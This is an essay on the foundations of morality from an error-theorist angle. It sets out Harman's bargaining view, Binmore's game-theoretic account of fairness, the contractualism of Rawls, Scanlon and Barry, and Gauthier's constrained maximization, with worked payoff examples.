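Most people believe that agreements made under duress aren't binding, which seems to show that some moral principles don't depend on any agreement. Harman replied that this principle is itself part of our moral agreement. People can use it to criticize other parts of the agreement, including terms that a weaker group accepted only because it had no choice.

He illustrated this with two societies that have practiced hereditary slavery for generations. In one, everyone accepts slavery, even the slaves, but only because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. Once the myth is gone, slavery violates the society's other principles, so by standards they already hold, the slaveholders ought to free their slaves. In the other society, none of the accepted moral principles counts against slavery. Harman thought we could call that society unjust and say that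 slavery should not exist there. But he did not think we could say it was wrong of the slaveholders to own slaves, because that would imply that they had a reason not to.

The same restriction applies to anyone outside the agreement. According to Harman, a moral demand applies only to people who accept it, or who would accept it if they knew the facts and reasoned well. He gives the example of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who is on his way to kill a bank manager and would find our moral objections funny. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman considered it a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill the manager. Lomasky pointed out that the killer would understand us if we told him he ought to kill the manager, so telling him he ought not to must make sense too. It sounds odd only because there is no point in saying it to him. Lomasky's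 account of the language seems better, but Harman could accept it and keep his explanation of how people arrive at moral rules.

Harman also considered how the second society might change. People revise their moral agreement partly to make it more coherent, and treating people differently because of who their parents were is somewhat arbitrary. But people also dislike change and want to satisfy their own desires, and for slaveholders these motives may be stronger. Slaves can give their masters a reason to accept new terms by organizing and threatening to rebel. The MIT notes suggest that much moral argument is disguised bargaining of this kind, and mention the campaign for women's suffrage and the labor movement. Reformers call the old rules unfair and hint that they may stop cooperating, while conservatives warn of chaos if everyone does the same.

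Animals can't organize a rebellion, so they can't bargain for better treatment. Harman thought that people object to cruelty to animals because it would be arbitrary to forbid cruelty only when the victim is human, and that this is why their concern for animals is so weak and unsteady. He explained the protection of infants similarly. Infants, as Lomasky later pointed out, are in a "notoriously poor bargaining position". People once found infanticide acceptable, and Harman believed they changed their minds largely for the sake of coherence. Those who can't threaten others or withhold anything from them must rely on other people's wish to be consistent, which often gives way to habit and self-interest.

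## Binmore: fairness as an evolved way to choose among stable arrangements

Harman attributed morality to tacit bargaining, but said little about how people who never explicitly negotiate settle on one set of terms. The British economist Ken Binmore proposed a mechanism in his book *Natural Justice* (2005). In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he presents his work as an attempt at the theory of morality Mackie had called for, one built on the facts of anthropology and the theorems of game theory. He argues that many arrangements can last in a group without outside enforcement, and that fairness evolved as a way of choosing among them.

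Most of Binmore's examples are small, such as who goes through a door first or how dinner guests divide a dish when there isn't enough. People usually settle these questions without discussion, and often without noticing them.

### Why many arrangements can last

Each farmer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma does better by stealing, whatever the other does. Binmore accepts this and thinks attempts to prove otherwise are fallacious. But real neighbors meet season after season, so a farmer who steals this year can suffer for it next year.

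Suppose each farmer refrains from stealing until the other steals, then steals every season after that. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A farmer who steals first gets 5 once and 1 in every later season, while one who refrains gets 3 every season. If the chance of another season is always better than even, refraining yields more. Neither farmer can then gain by changing only his own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

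The same threat can support much less equal arrangements. Suppose A never steals, but B steals from A every fourth season. A then averages 2.25 a season and B averages 3.5. If A cares enough about the future, he will put up with this, because permanent theft on both sides would leave him with 1 a season.

The general result is the folk theorem, so called because several game theorists discovered it independently in the early 1950s. If the same players repeat a game indefinitely and are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. For each farmer that payoff is 1, since he can always get at least 1 by stealing.

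Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, adds that people must be able to watch one another without much effort, as they could in small bands of hunter-gatherers. The punishments are seldom severe. Although diamond traders in Antwerp permanently exclude anyone they suspect of cheating, neighbors are more likely to greet an offender a little coldly. Hunter-gatherers first laugh at him, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists.

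Repeated interaction explains how people can cooperate without Hobbes's sovereign, but it allows many stable arrangements, and people have to settle on one. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, summarizing the theory, notes that competition between groups may favor efficient arrangements. Many of those remain, however, and each person prefers the ones that give him more. A leader could choose for everyone, but the hunter-gatherers in Binmore's account had no leaders, and he thinks they used fairness to choose instead.

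### From sharing food to imagining being someone else

Binmore traces fairness to food sharing, which vampire bats also practice, in effect insuring one another against hunger. A bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die. A hungry bat begs from its roostmates, which sometimes bring up blood for it and are much more likely to do so if it has helped them before.

Suppose two early humans, Adam and Eve, forage separately, and each is equally likely to come home with nothing. A mouthful is worth far more to a starving person than to a full one, so both gain from a rule that the lucky one shares. Neither knows who will be lucky tomorrow, so each has to consider the rule from both sides. They don't need to negotiate, because natural selection can lead animals to behave as if they had signed an insurance contract. The folk theorem explains why they would keep to it.

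Binmore sees a close parallel with Rawls's original position, in which people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it. He thinks the idea appeals to people because it is a stylized version of how they already judge fairness. However, the original position requires more imagination than insurance does, because Adam may really go hungry tomorrow but can only imagine being Eve.

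Binmore suggests that people learned to take this step within families. Natural selection leads animals to give some weight to their relatives' welfare, such as one eighth for a full cousin. People could therefore count a relative's gains as partly their own, and they extended the habit to outsiders by treating them as honorary relatives. They may have done this by mistake at first, but the habit could last wherever it happened to produce a stable arrangement among strangers.

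To judge fairness in this way, people must be able to compare being Adam with being Eve. Binmore calls these comparisons empathetic preferences. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, repeats one of his examples. Someone might rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf, given that Eve is modest, than Adam eating an apple, given that Adam likes apples but doesn't mind being naked. The person comparing them considers Adam's and Eve's tastes but doesn't have to care about either person.

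John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, such preferences amount to an exchange rate between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. Binmore expresses this rate by assigning each person a number, called a social index. People pick up these numbers from their culture, largely by imitating those they admire. An error theorist can therefore take the common scale that the egalitarian solution needs from facts about a society, without assuming that the scale is morally correct.

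Binmore's main anthropological evidence is that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari to Greenland had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, fairly equally. He infers that all humans inherit the same basic way of judging fairness, while their cultures supply different scales. He also notes that people in these societies hoarded food when they could and watched enviously to see who had what.

Binmore infers a lot from a few dozen societies. *Binmore's Humeanism* (2006) criticizes his tendency to draw far-reaching conclusions about human nature from limited historical evidence. Ślepowroński points out that nearly all of Binmore's examples come from groups whose food lasts only a few days, and that most surviving hunter-gatherers live where farming is difficult. Each of these groups might have discovered that sharing was the best insurance, even if humans inherited nothing like the original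 position.

The economist Robert Sugden raised a simpler alternative in his published comment on Binmore's lecture. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the first to arrive goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they resent anyone who breaks it. Neither driver needs to imagine being the other. Binmore agreed that most norms develop this way but maintained that fairness norms are special. Binmore's theory has the advantage when people have no rule for a new problem, but Sugden's explanation seems sufficient for many of the everyday cases Binmore uses.

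### Why enforcement changes the result

Binmore illustrates the choice of an arrangement with a game in which Adam and Eve must agree on one of ten places to meet. If they don't meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows how much more than this each would get at the five most important places, based on the payoffs that Ślepowroński reproduces from *Natural Justice*.

| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total | Nash product |
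|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 28 | 46 | 504 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |
| 9 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 240 |

Suppose a unit counts the same for both, and they choose without knowing which of them will be Adam. Each then expects an average gain of 26 at place 8 and 24 at place 6. If someone will hold them to their choice, both should pick place 8, which has the largest total gain. Harsanyi reached this utilitarian result, and Binmore thinks he was right if the choice is enforced.

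Without enforcement, whoever turns out to be Eve will object, because she gets 16 at place 8 and would have got 24 at place 6. As Sugden explains, Binmore lets either party demand that they start again if she dislikes her role. A choice is then stable only if neither has a reason to demand this, so their gains have to be equal. They meet at place 6, the egalitarian solution.

Harsanyi and Rawls avoided this problem by assuming that people would feel bound by the imaginary agreement. Harsanyi called this moral commitment, and Rawls called it a natural duty. Binmore objects that they invented an enforcer. An error theorist should agree, since she denies that any duty exists before an agreement. Binmore accepts that an all-powerful and benevolent government would have reason to decide on utilitarian grounds. But police officers and judges have interests of their own, so he treats them as players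 in the game too.

The absence of a government doesn't guarantee the egalitarian result, because peer pressure might also enforce a bargain. Binmore lists strong peer pressure among the forms of outside enforcement that would make fairness norms utilitarian, yet he also describes hunter-gatherers who control one another through ridicule and expulsion. By the folk theorem, such threats could keep Eve at place 8, where she still gains 16. Binmore replies that the method of choosing must be self-enforcing too, because people will cheat on it whenever they can. But a group that ridicules people who hoard meat might also ridicule anyone who reopens a settled question.

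### How power shapes what counts as fair

Power affects Binmore's solution in two ways. The first is through the fallback, which he takes to be the current state of affairs, however people arrived at it. As with the rich and poor parties earlier, a party with a better fallback gets a larger share.

Power also affects the scale. In the general version of the egalitarian solution, each person's gain is in proportion to his or her social index:

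Adam's gain / Adam's index = Eve's gain / Eve's index

Psychologists who study fairness had arrived at the same formula, which they called equity theory. In their experiments, people tended to consider a division fair if each person gained in proportion to their worth. The psychologists found that ideas of worth vary with context but had no general account of how.

Binmore argues that bargaining strength determines the scale in the long run. He expects that Adam and Eve would choose the Nash solution, place 7, if they bargained face to face. Adam would gain 30 there and Eve 20. With equal indices, they would consider place 6 fair, and Adam would gain only 24. But people imitate their more successful neighbors, and Binmore expects this imitation to change how they value one another until the fair outcome matches the one they would have reached by bargaining. In this case, Adam's index has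 to rise to one and a half times Eve's. Both of them may then sincerely believe that place 7 treats them equally.

This is an unusual kind of egalitarianism. Ślepowroński cites Christoph Schmidt-Petri's objection that such outcomes may have little to do with equality of anything. He also cites Mozaffar Qizilbash's objection that Rawls designed the original position to keep status out. Binmore concedes the point about power, and holds that fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. His theory therefore gives much the same terms in the long run as self-interested bargaining would.

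Fairness can still make a difference when circumstances change faster than the scale does. Suppose Adam and Eve later have 100 units of money to divide, both value money at face value, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution is now an even split, but the old scale gives Adam 60 and Eve 40, an advantage he could no longer get by bargaining. The same delay can protect the weak from someone who has recently become strong, and it spares people from renegotiating whenever power shifts, which was a problem for Buchanan.

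Hunter-gatherers may have shared equally because none could trap the others in a bad arrangement. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, notes that a discontented hunter-gatherer could leave but a slave could not, and suggests that this may explain why many later societies were so unequal. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* offers a rival theory, arguing that when individuals can choose their partners, the other encounters open to them determine the proportions in which they share.

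### Do people care about others for their own sake?

Binmore's account relies mainly on self-interest and concern for relatives. Seabright argues that this leaves him with a dilemma. If hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough for the folk theorem to apply, they could have bargained openly, and a sense of fairness would only have put people who had it at a disadvantage. If they watched less closely, selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone, for example by eating some of the honey they found in the forest and hiding the rest.

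Seabright's solution is that people evolved to repay kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off. Researchers call this strong reciprocity. Gintis (2006) also defends it in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, and adds that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable when a game has several players.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, answers that a sense of fairness evolved before language, when nobody could negotiate. He also thinks that monitoring takes little effort in a small community, and recalls that his neighbors in a village enjoyed keeping track of him. People who fail to shun a cheat risk being shunned themselves. These are good answers about behavior in camp, but they don't explain why anyone would bring back the honey. Binmore rejects Gintis's stability requirement because no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated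 game could meet it.

Both sides also appeal to experiments. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. In related games where players can contribute to a common fund, about 90 percent give nothing once they have had practice. Binmore concludes that beginners bring habits from everyday life, where games repeat, and drop them as they learn. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger found that the Orma of East Africa gave generously in such a game. Her assistants had immediately recognized the game as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villagers enforce this custom strictly.

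But learning doesn't always make people more selfish. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to punish those who gave nothing, and after about ten rounds most people were cooperating. The punishers gained nothing by it, since they would not meet the same players again. Binmore replies that the result requires only a little anger at free riders.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Binmore accepts that most people make small sacrifices for strangers. In his model of a labor market with 8 employers and 9 workers, each player has a one in eight chance of being a committed reciprocator. That is enough for an equilibrium in which selfish players also offer high wages and work hard until near the end of the game. Seabright likewise argues that a few genuine reciprocators can give everyone else a reason to behave well.

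They disagree more about what to do when cooperation fails. Binmore wants institutions that would still work after people had learned every way to cheat, so he would keep auditing tax returns. Don Ross defends him in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, arguing that Gintis neglects the requirements Binmore's theory must meet to guide institutional design. Seabright replies that harsher penalties can backfire, because honest taxpayers may take them as a sign that many others are cheating. He adds that the legal system would collapse if every police officer and judge acted only from self-interest.

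### Can a history of fairness recommend anything?

Binmore describes his theory as an explanation of fairness norms, but he also hopes that people will use the original position to guide large reforms. He claims no moral authority for this hope and says that it reflects his upbringing. If enough influential people share it, they can change society because they want to. His advice is consistent with error theory because it applies only to people who have the aims it serves.

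However, people may not be able to live by this kind of advice alone. Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, argues that if Binmore is right about how morality works, actual moral practice must include categorical imperatives. Mackie could have agreed, since he thought institutions such as promising make demands on people regardless of what they want.

Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that the theory is vulnerable to moral skepticism. Once people learn that past power relations shaped their sense of fairness, they may see no reason to trust it. Binmore compares giving up moral absolutes to losing religious faith, after which daily life goes on much as before. That may reassure people who fear that society would collapse, but it gives Eve no reason to accept 20 when she learns why Adam's index is higher than hers. But she still has to agree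 on something with Adam, and a different scale will help her only if he accepts it.

The theory also covers only part of morality. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Psychology of Justice*, point out that moral judgment depends on process as much as on outcome. If a butler is killed, people care about who killed him, how and why, as well as about his death. A theory about dividing gains does little to explain these concerns, or why Harman's surgeon must not cut up one patient to save five.

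In the journal *Œconomia*, Ślepowroński argues that the theory can even undermine egalitarian policies. Binmore often warns that norms work badly outside the setting where they evolved. If so, a liking for equal shares that suited small bands may be a poor guide for a modern economy. Binmore also fails to compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, such as markets, laws and chains of command, which large societies rely on heavily. Someone could accept Binmore's whole account of how fairness evolved and still conclude that governments should not redistribute wealth. Ślepowroński would use fairness mainly for local matters and leave larger ones to other institutions.

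These objections weaken Binmore's case for large egalitarian reforms, but they don't show that inequality is better. Hierarchies also arose under past conditions, and markets can't operate until people have settled who owns what. Binmore's own account of the scale supports inegalitarian conclusions more than these objections do. Where power has been very unequal for a long time, he would expect most people to consider very unequal shares fair, so a reformer who appealed to their sense of fairness would get little response. Binmore thinks it can be pointless to urge reforms a society isn't ready for, such as the abolition of slavery in the ancient world.

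## The rival view: agreement among equals

On Binmore's account, people who have been weak for generations may come to regard small shares as fair, and nothing in his theory implies that they are mistaken. Contractualists think this problem arises because power shapes the terms of the agreement, so they ask what people would accept as equals.

### The case for leaving power out

Suppose Omar has dug the only well in a desert, and Ruth will die without water. He offers her water if she will be his servant for life. Ruth gains by accepting, and Omar has not made her worse off, so his offer satisfies Gauthier's Lockean proviso. Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains hardly helps her either. Suppose bare survival is worth 90 percent of the most she could gain, and improving her terms beyond that would steadily reduce Omar's gain to nothing. The rule then gives each of them about 91 percent of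 their best possible gain, which leaves Ruth with little more than survival.

Contractualists argue that Ruth's consent doesn't justify the terms, because it shows only that she prefers servitude to death. If she had arrived with a full water tank, she would have refused the same terms. Her thirst explains why she accepts them, but Omar can't offer it to her as a justification.

### Rawls's veil of ignorance

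Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, removed bargaining advantages by putting the people in the original position behind a "veil of ignorance". They choose principles for their society without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value in life. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, and that they will need liberties, opportunities and income whatever their aims are. They take no interest in one another's interests, but each of them might turn out to be Ruth and so has a selfish reason to care what happens to her.

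The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* uses Locke's social contract to show why the veil of ignorance matters. Locke's parties start with equal political rights, but they know their sex, wealth and social position. Women and men with little property could rationally give up their political rights in exchange for the benefits of government, leaving only a small class of propertied men with the vote. Behind the veil, the parties don't know whether they would keep the vote or lose it under such an agreement.

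Rawls thought the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all and benefit everyone, especially the worst off.

| | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate inequality | 14 | 30 | 22 |
| Great inequality | 8 | 50 | 29 |

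Rawls's second principle selects moderate inequality, because the worse-off group does best under it. If each unit of income is worth the same to everyone, self-interested people who reasoned as Harsanyi expected would choose great inequality, because it has the highest average income. Rawls doubted that people who see themselves as equals would accept worse prospects just so that others could gain more. But according to the London Review of Books' *Someone Else's Shoes*, the political philosopher Brian Barry sided with Harsanyi about what self-interest recommends. Barry thought that if the parties choose Rawls's principles, they must already have some idea of justice.

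### Scanlon's test

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". His version needs no veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people in Scanlon's version know their own circumstances and want to be able to justify themselves to others for its own sake. A contractarian may also want to justify himself, but only because it helps him get others to cooperate.

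We apply the test to the well by comparing the objections to each principle. If owners may demand anything they like for water, Ruth loses her freedom. If owners must share water they don't need, Omar loses some income. Her objection is much stronger, so she can reasonably reject the first principle and he can't reasonably reject the second. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so a thousand people who would each like a slightly greener garden can't add their complaints together to outweigh Ruth's.

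People can also object to how a principle treats them. Suppose a lawn will survive if no more than a tenth of the population walks on it. A rule that reserves the lawn for a privileged racial minority leaves the others no worse off than a rule that keeps everyone off. They can still reject the rule because it shows disrespect by treating race as a reason for privilege.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles. He calls his form of justification interactive because Omar must weigh his reasons against Ruth's to tell whether his objection is good enough. In Gauthier's theory, her reasons matter to Omar only if he happens to care about her or she can affect him.

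Elizabeth Ashford argued that interactive justification gives well-off people an extremely demanding duty to help those in need, and Scanlon accepts that this conflicts with many of our considered judgments. Harman's explanation was that most people recognize a weaker duty because the rich can hold out against a stronger one, an ability that Scanlon's test ignores. Someone who thinks the weaker duty is about right therefore has a reason to doubt the test.

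### Barry's two kinds of justice

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry divided accounts of justice into two kinds. He called the contractarian kind justice as mutual advantage. In the other, justice as impartiality, people accept rules that they can justify to those in every position, whether or not they depend on those people for anything.

Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains why Barry rejected the first kind. Barry thought a theory of justice has to identify which rules are just and explain why people would follow them, and that the two answers have to fit together. Self-interest gives people a reason to make a mutually advantageous agreement and then a reason to cheat on it. Gauthier denied that cheating would benefit them in the long run. Cross considers this a strange way to settle what justice is. He thinks justice is supposed to overcome self-interest, and a bargain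 only organizes it, even if everyone complies.

Barry's own theory has three premises: human beings are fundamentally equal, inequalities must be justifiable to those who get the least, and nobody can justify a policy to its losers just by pointing out how well others do under it. He adopted Scanlon's test instead of the veil because he thought people who know nothing about their own circumstances can't really reach an agreement.

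Albert Weale objected that Barry's premises already establish his conclusions, so the imagined agreement adds nothing. Barry considered the agreement only a useful way to organize the argument. Matt Matravers suggested that Barry was really showing what follows if people accept fundamental equality, and Cross reports that Barry agreed. If Omar does not accept fundamental equality, Barry's argument gives him no reason to share his water.

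### Guilt and the powerless

The case for contractualism also depends on what is wrong with contractarianism. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood raised two objections to contractarianism in a 2010 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them in its article on the subject.

One objection to contractarianism is that it explains wrongdoing as a kind of imprudence. Suppose Omar and Ruth make a fair agreement, and he secretly breaks it by cutting her water supply, so that she falls ill. If the rules bind him only because they serve his interests, he should be annoyed with himself, as he would be after a bad investment. But if he felt guilty, he would be thinking about the harm to Ruth.

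The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers several replies. One is that the Lockean proviso and the bargaining procedure both take account of other people's concerns. This does not answer Southwood, because Omar considers those concerns only to secure Ruth's cooperation. Another is that Kantians face the same objection, since they explain moral motivation by the agent's own rationality. If so, Kantian contractualists share the problem, but contractarians still have it.

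Gauthier's "liberal individual" provides a better answer. People who live under mutually beneficial rules may come to care about the rules and about one another, even if self-interest led them to adopt them. Mackie's soldiers likewise had a selfish reason to want a sense of honor. Contractarians can therefore explain why people would want to be capable of guilt. They can't show that someone who can't feel guilt has overlooked anything except his own interests. An error theorist won't expect them to, since she denies there is any further moral fact to overlook.

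Southwood's other objection is that we owe certain duties to everyone, however little power they have. Contractarians can't explain this, because treating a truly powerless person as an equal may not be advantageous. The Lockean proviso doesn't solve this, since differences in talent could still let some people dominate others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious problem.

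A contractarian who accepts error theory can reply that the objection assumes a moral fact about what everyone is owed. That is a good defense against the charge that her theory is false, but someone deciding which morality to adopt may want it to protect powerless people, and can reject a contractarian morality for that reason. Contractualists don't automatically avoid the problem. Stark points out in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls also endorsed Hume's idea that justice applies only if people are equal in ability.

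### What supports equal standing without moral facts?

An error theorist can't say that people are equals as a matter of moral fact. She can't use Scanlon's own foundation either, because if Ruth's objection is stronger than Omar's regardless of what anyone wants, what makes it stronger is the kind of fact that Mackie argued doesn't exist.

She can say instead that many people care about living with others as equals. Rawls came close to this when he explained why an agreement that nobody made should interest anyone. He said the original position expresses conditions that "we do in fact accept", or that reflection might persuade us to accept. Barry, according to the London Review of Books, called the desire for agreed grounds "an original impulse of human nature". People can act on such a desire without believing that equality is objectively valuable, just as they can want clean streets without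 believing that clean streets are objectively valuable.

This view gives Omar no reason to help Ruth if he lacks the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* quotes Gauthier's demand that a moral theory show that its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason". Barry thought it absurd to expect a theory to pick people up "by the scruff of the neck" and make them just. Contractarians can't make everyone just either, since Omar might do better with no agreement.

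The greater difficulty is that the desire may not extend to enough people. Barry wanted it to cover people in poor countries and people not yet born, but the London Review of Books doubts that ordinary life produces so wide a concern. People who value equal respect also disagree about what it involves. Gerald Gaus thinks it means imposing only rules that each person has reason, by his own standards, to prefer to having no rules. One person who thinks the needy are undeserving can then block a duty to help them. Scanlon questions whether this respects the needy. He grants that the disagreement is moral in a broad sense, but an error theorist has to treat it as a difference in what people want.

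Constructivists hope to avoid this dependence on what people want by deriving equality from commitments everyone has simply by acting or reasoning. Kant made the most famous attempt. Scanlon finds it unconvincing, and suspects that it appeals to people because they want to live with others on Kant's terms. He rests his own view on claims about reasons, which he calls bedrock, or perhaps "shifting sand".

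Southwood, in *A Deliberative Model of Contractualism*, sought an alternative because he thought both existing models faced "apparently devastating objections". He considered Scanlon's test circular. On his view, we can't tell that Omar's objection to sharing is unreasonable unless we already know that refusing would be wrong. *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Southwood's alternative, in which morality is the code people would agree on if they deliberated perfectly. Good deliberators are sincere, listen to others, try to persuade them and check their own commitments for consistency. Southwood argues that by deliberating with others we already treat them as people who share the authority to make rules and hold us to them.

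A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people also think of themselves as parents, citizens or members of a profession, and may rationally give those roles priority. It adds that there is little reason to expect people who deliberate well to all agree on the same code. Omar has a simpler option, which is to give Ruth orders. A group of slaveholders could follow all of Southwood's norms among themselves. To show that they must include their slaves, Southwood has to assume that everyone affected is entitled to take part, which is already a large part of equal standing.

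Equality could also be one of the terms of the bargain, as it was for Hobbes's equally dangerous people. A strong group might accept equality too, as insurance against becoming weak. Suppose it gets an income of 15 by dominating a weaker group, which gets 5, while equal standing would give each group 11 because nobody would have to pay for guards. If the groups have a one in four chance of changing places, domination gives the strong group 12.5 on average, which is more than it would get from equality. A strong group that isn't especially afraid of ending up weak will prefer equality only if the chance of changing places is above 40 percent.

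This argument doesn't rely on moral facts or goodwill, but it makes equality depend on power again. Equality would protect people who are dangerous or who might one day change places with the strong, but Southwood's second objection was about people who fit neither description. Of the three answers, the appeal to a shared attitude suits an error theorist best, because it can cover powerless people and doesn't imply that those who lack the attitude are bound too. Bargaining may then give some of those who lack it a reason to go along.

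### Is freedom from coercion any better grounded?

Gauthier, a contractarian, excluded gains from coercion before his parties began to bargain. This weakens the complaint contractarians may make that contractualists put morality into the agreement before it starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules about how to reach an agreement need a source outside that agreement. Contractarians can defend the usual rule against force on prudential grounds, because threats make an agreement insecure.

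However, the same article finds little difference between threatening people with violence and letting the threat of poverty persuade them to accept bad terms. Ruth will leave Omar when she finds another well, just as she would leave a gunman when he ran out of bullets. If the risk of her leaving is a reason to exclude threats from the starting point, it is also a reason to exclude desperate need. If she can never leave, Omar has no prudential reason to exclude either.

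The ban on coercion therefore needs the same kinds of support as equal standing. Most people hate being coerced, Gauthier argued that rational people would refuse to cooperate on coerced terms, and people who fear one another would agree to a ban. The ban's one advantage is that more people would support it, since nearly everyone fears violence, while fewer people want to give up the benefits of talent or wealth. Hobbes and Buchanan assumed neither the ban nor equal standing, so Buchanan's theory allowed for a slave contract. An error theorist who wants to rule that contract out is already relying on what people care about, and some of them care about equality too.

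## Whether rational parties would keep the bargain

Omar or Ruth may later do better by breaking their agreement, whatever its terms. Hobbes's Foole, who says in his heart that "there is no such thing as justice", would break it. He accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but he asks why it would be unreasonable to break one when doing so benefits him.

Hobbes replied to the Foole that nobody survives a war of everyone against everyone without allies. Allies will accept a known covenant-breaker only by mistake, which he can't count on. If he breaks his word and prospers, he was lucky, but he still chose badly. This is a good answer to someone who is likely to be found out, but the Foole can say that he breaks his word only when he is almost certain to get away with it.

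Jean Hampton found a more general difficulty in Hobbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma. If people fight in the state of nature because they are greedy and afraid, they will still be so after making a contract, and will break it. If they fight because each of them reasons as in a prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning will lead each of them to break the contract. A sovereign who punished cheats would change the payoffs, but people would first have to put him in power and obey him, and each of them could leave that work to the others.

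Gauthier faces the same dilemma, because he also thinks people need morality where self-interest leads them to an outcome that is bad for everyone. Something about them has to change when they agree, and he argues that it is how they make decisions.

### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. If the two farmers can see each other's dispositions and both are constrained maximizers, neither steals and each gets 3. A straightforward maximizer gets only 1, because nobody who sees his disposition will cooperate with him.

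Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes how Gauthier weighed this argument against the rival argument that a farmer does better by stealing no matter what the other farmer does, so he must also do better by being disposed to steal. The rival argument fails if the other farmer is a constrained maximizer, because what he does depends on what he thinks his neighbor is like.

Real people can't read one another's dispositions perfectly. Gauthier assumed that they are "translucent", meaning that they can judge one another better than by guessing. To work out how good their judgment has to be, he set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a cheat at 0. Mutual cooperation pays u″ and mutual defection pays u′, which is lower. Three probabilities also matter:

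- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one and exploits her.

All other meetings end in mutual defection, so everyone starts from u′. A constrained maximizer has a chance rp of gaining u″ − u′ by cooperating, and a chance (1 − r)q of losing u′ to a cheat. A straightforward maximizer has a chance rq of gaining 1 − u′ by exploiting someone. Their expected payoffs are:

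constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The first is larger when:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it shrinks as cheats become rarer. If u″ is 2/3 and u′ is 1/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r.

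| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 times q |
| 1/5 | 6 times q |
| 1/2 | 3 times q |
| 9/10 | 2.1 times q |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they cooperate 60 percent of the time (p), and when one meets a straightforward maximizer, it is exploited 10 percent of the time (q). Constrained maximizers then average a payoff of 0.42 and straightforward maximizers 0.37. If straightforward maximizers get better at cheating and q rises to 20 percent, both groups average 0.40.

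With p at 60 percent and q at 10 percent, a person does better by being constrained only if more than a fifth of the population already is. Like Mackie's grudgers, constrained maximizers do well once there are enough of them, but the argument gives nobody a reason to be among the first. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works only for one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because she can treat r as a fact about them. If they are choosing their dispositions too, r depends on what they expect of one another, and they can't work that out from the formula.

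Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, also points out that Gauthier's argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that people benefit from being trustworthy. Gauthier needed a separate argument to show that they benefit from insisting on fair terms.

### Seeming constrained

The Foole can reply that he would do better still by only seeming constrained. The formula uses averages, and some people lie better than average. Suppose one woman can fool constrained maximizers 30 percent of the time, while other cheats manage 10 percent. In the population that is half constrained, she averages 0.43 by cheating and 0.42 by being constrained, so she should cheat. Constrained maximizers have a reason to get better at spotting her, though she also has a reason to hide better.

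A disposition may also be beneficial to have but irrational to act on. A shopkeeper known for fighting every robber will deter most of them, but if a man with a gun comes in anyway, it is still foolish to fight him. Gauthier's farmer is in a similar position once she is sure her neighbor will keep his side of the agreement, because she would then gain 2 by stealing. Her disposition may make her unable to steal, much as chains would have held Mackie's soldiers at their posts, but if she is able to steal, she needs a reason not to. Gauthier held that when it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but the shopkeeper seems to be a counterexample.

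An error theorist needs to establish less than Gauthier wanted to. If people can form habits of honesty, and those habits usually benefit them, she has a reason to encourage the habits even if not every honest act is rational. This depends on people being capable of such habits, and Hampton doubted that purely self-interested people could motivate themselves to keep agreements without some natural inclination to morality.

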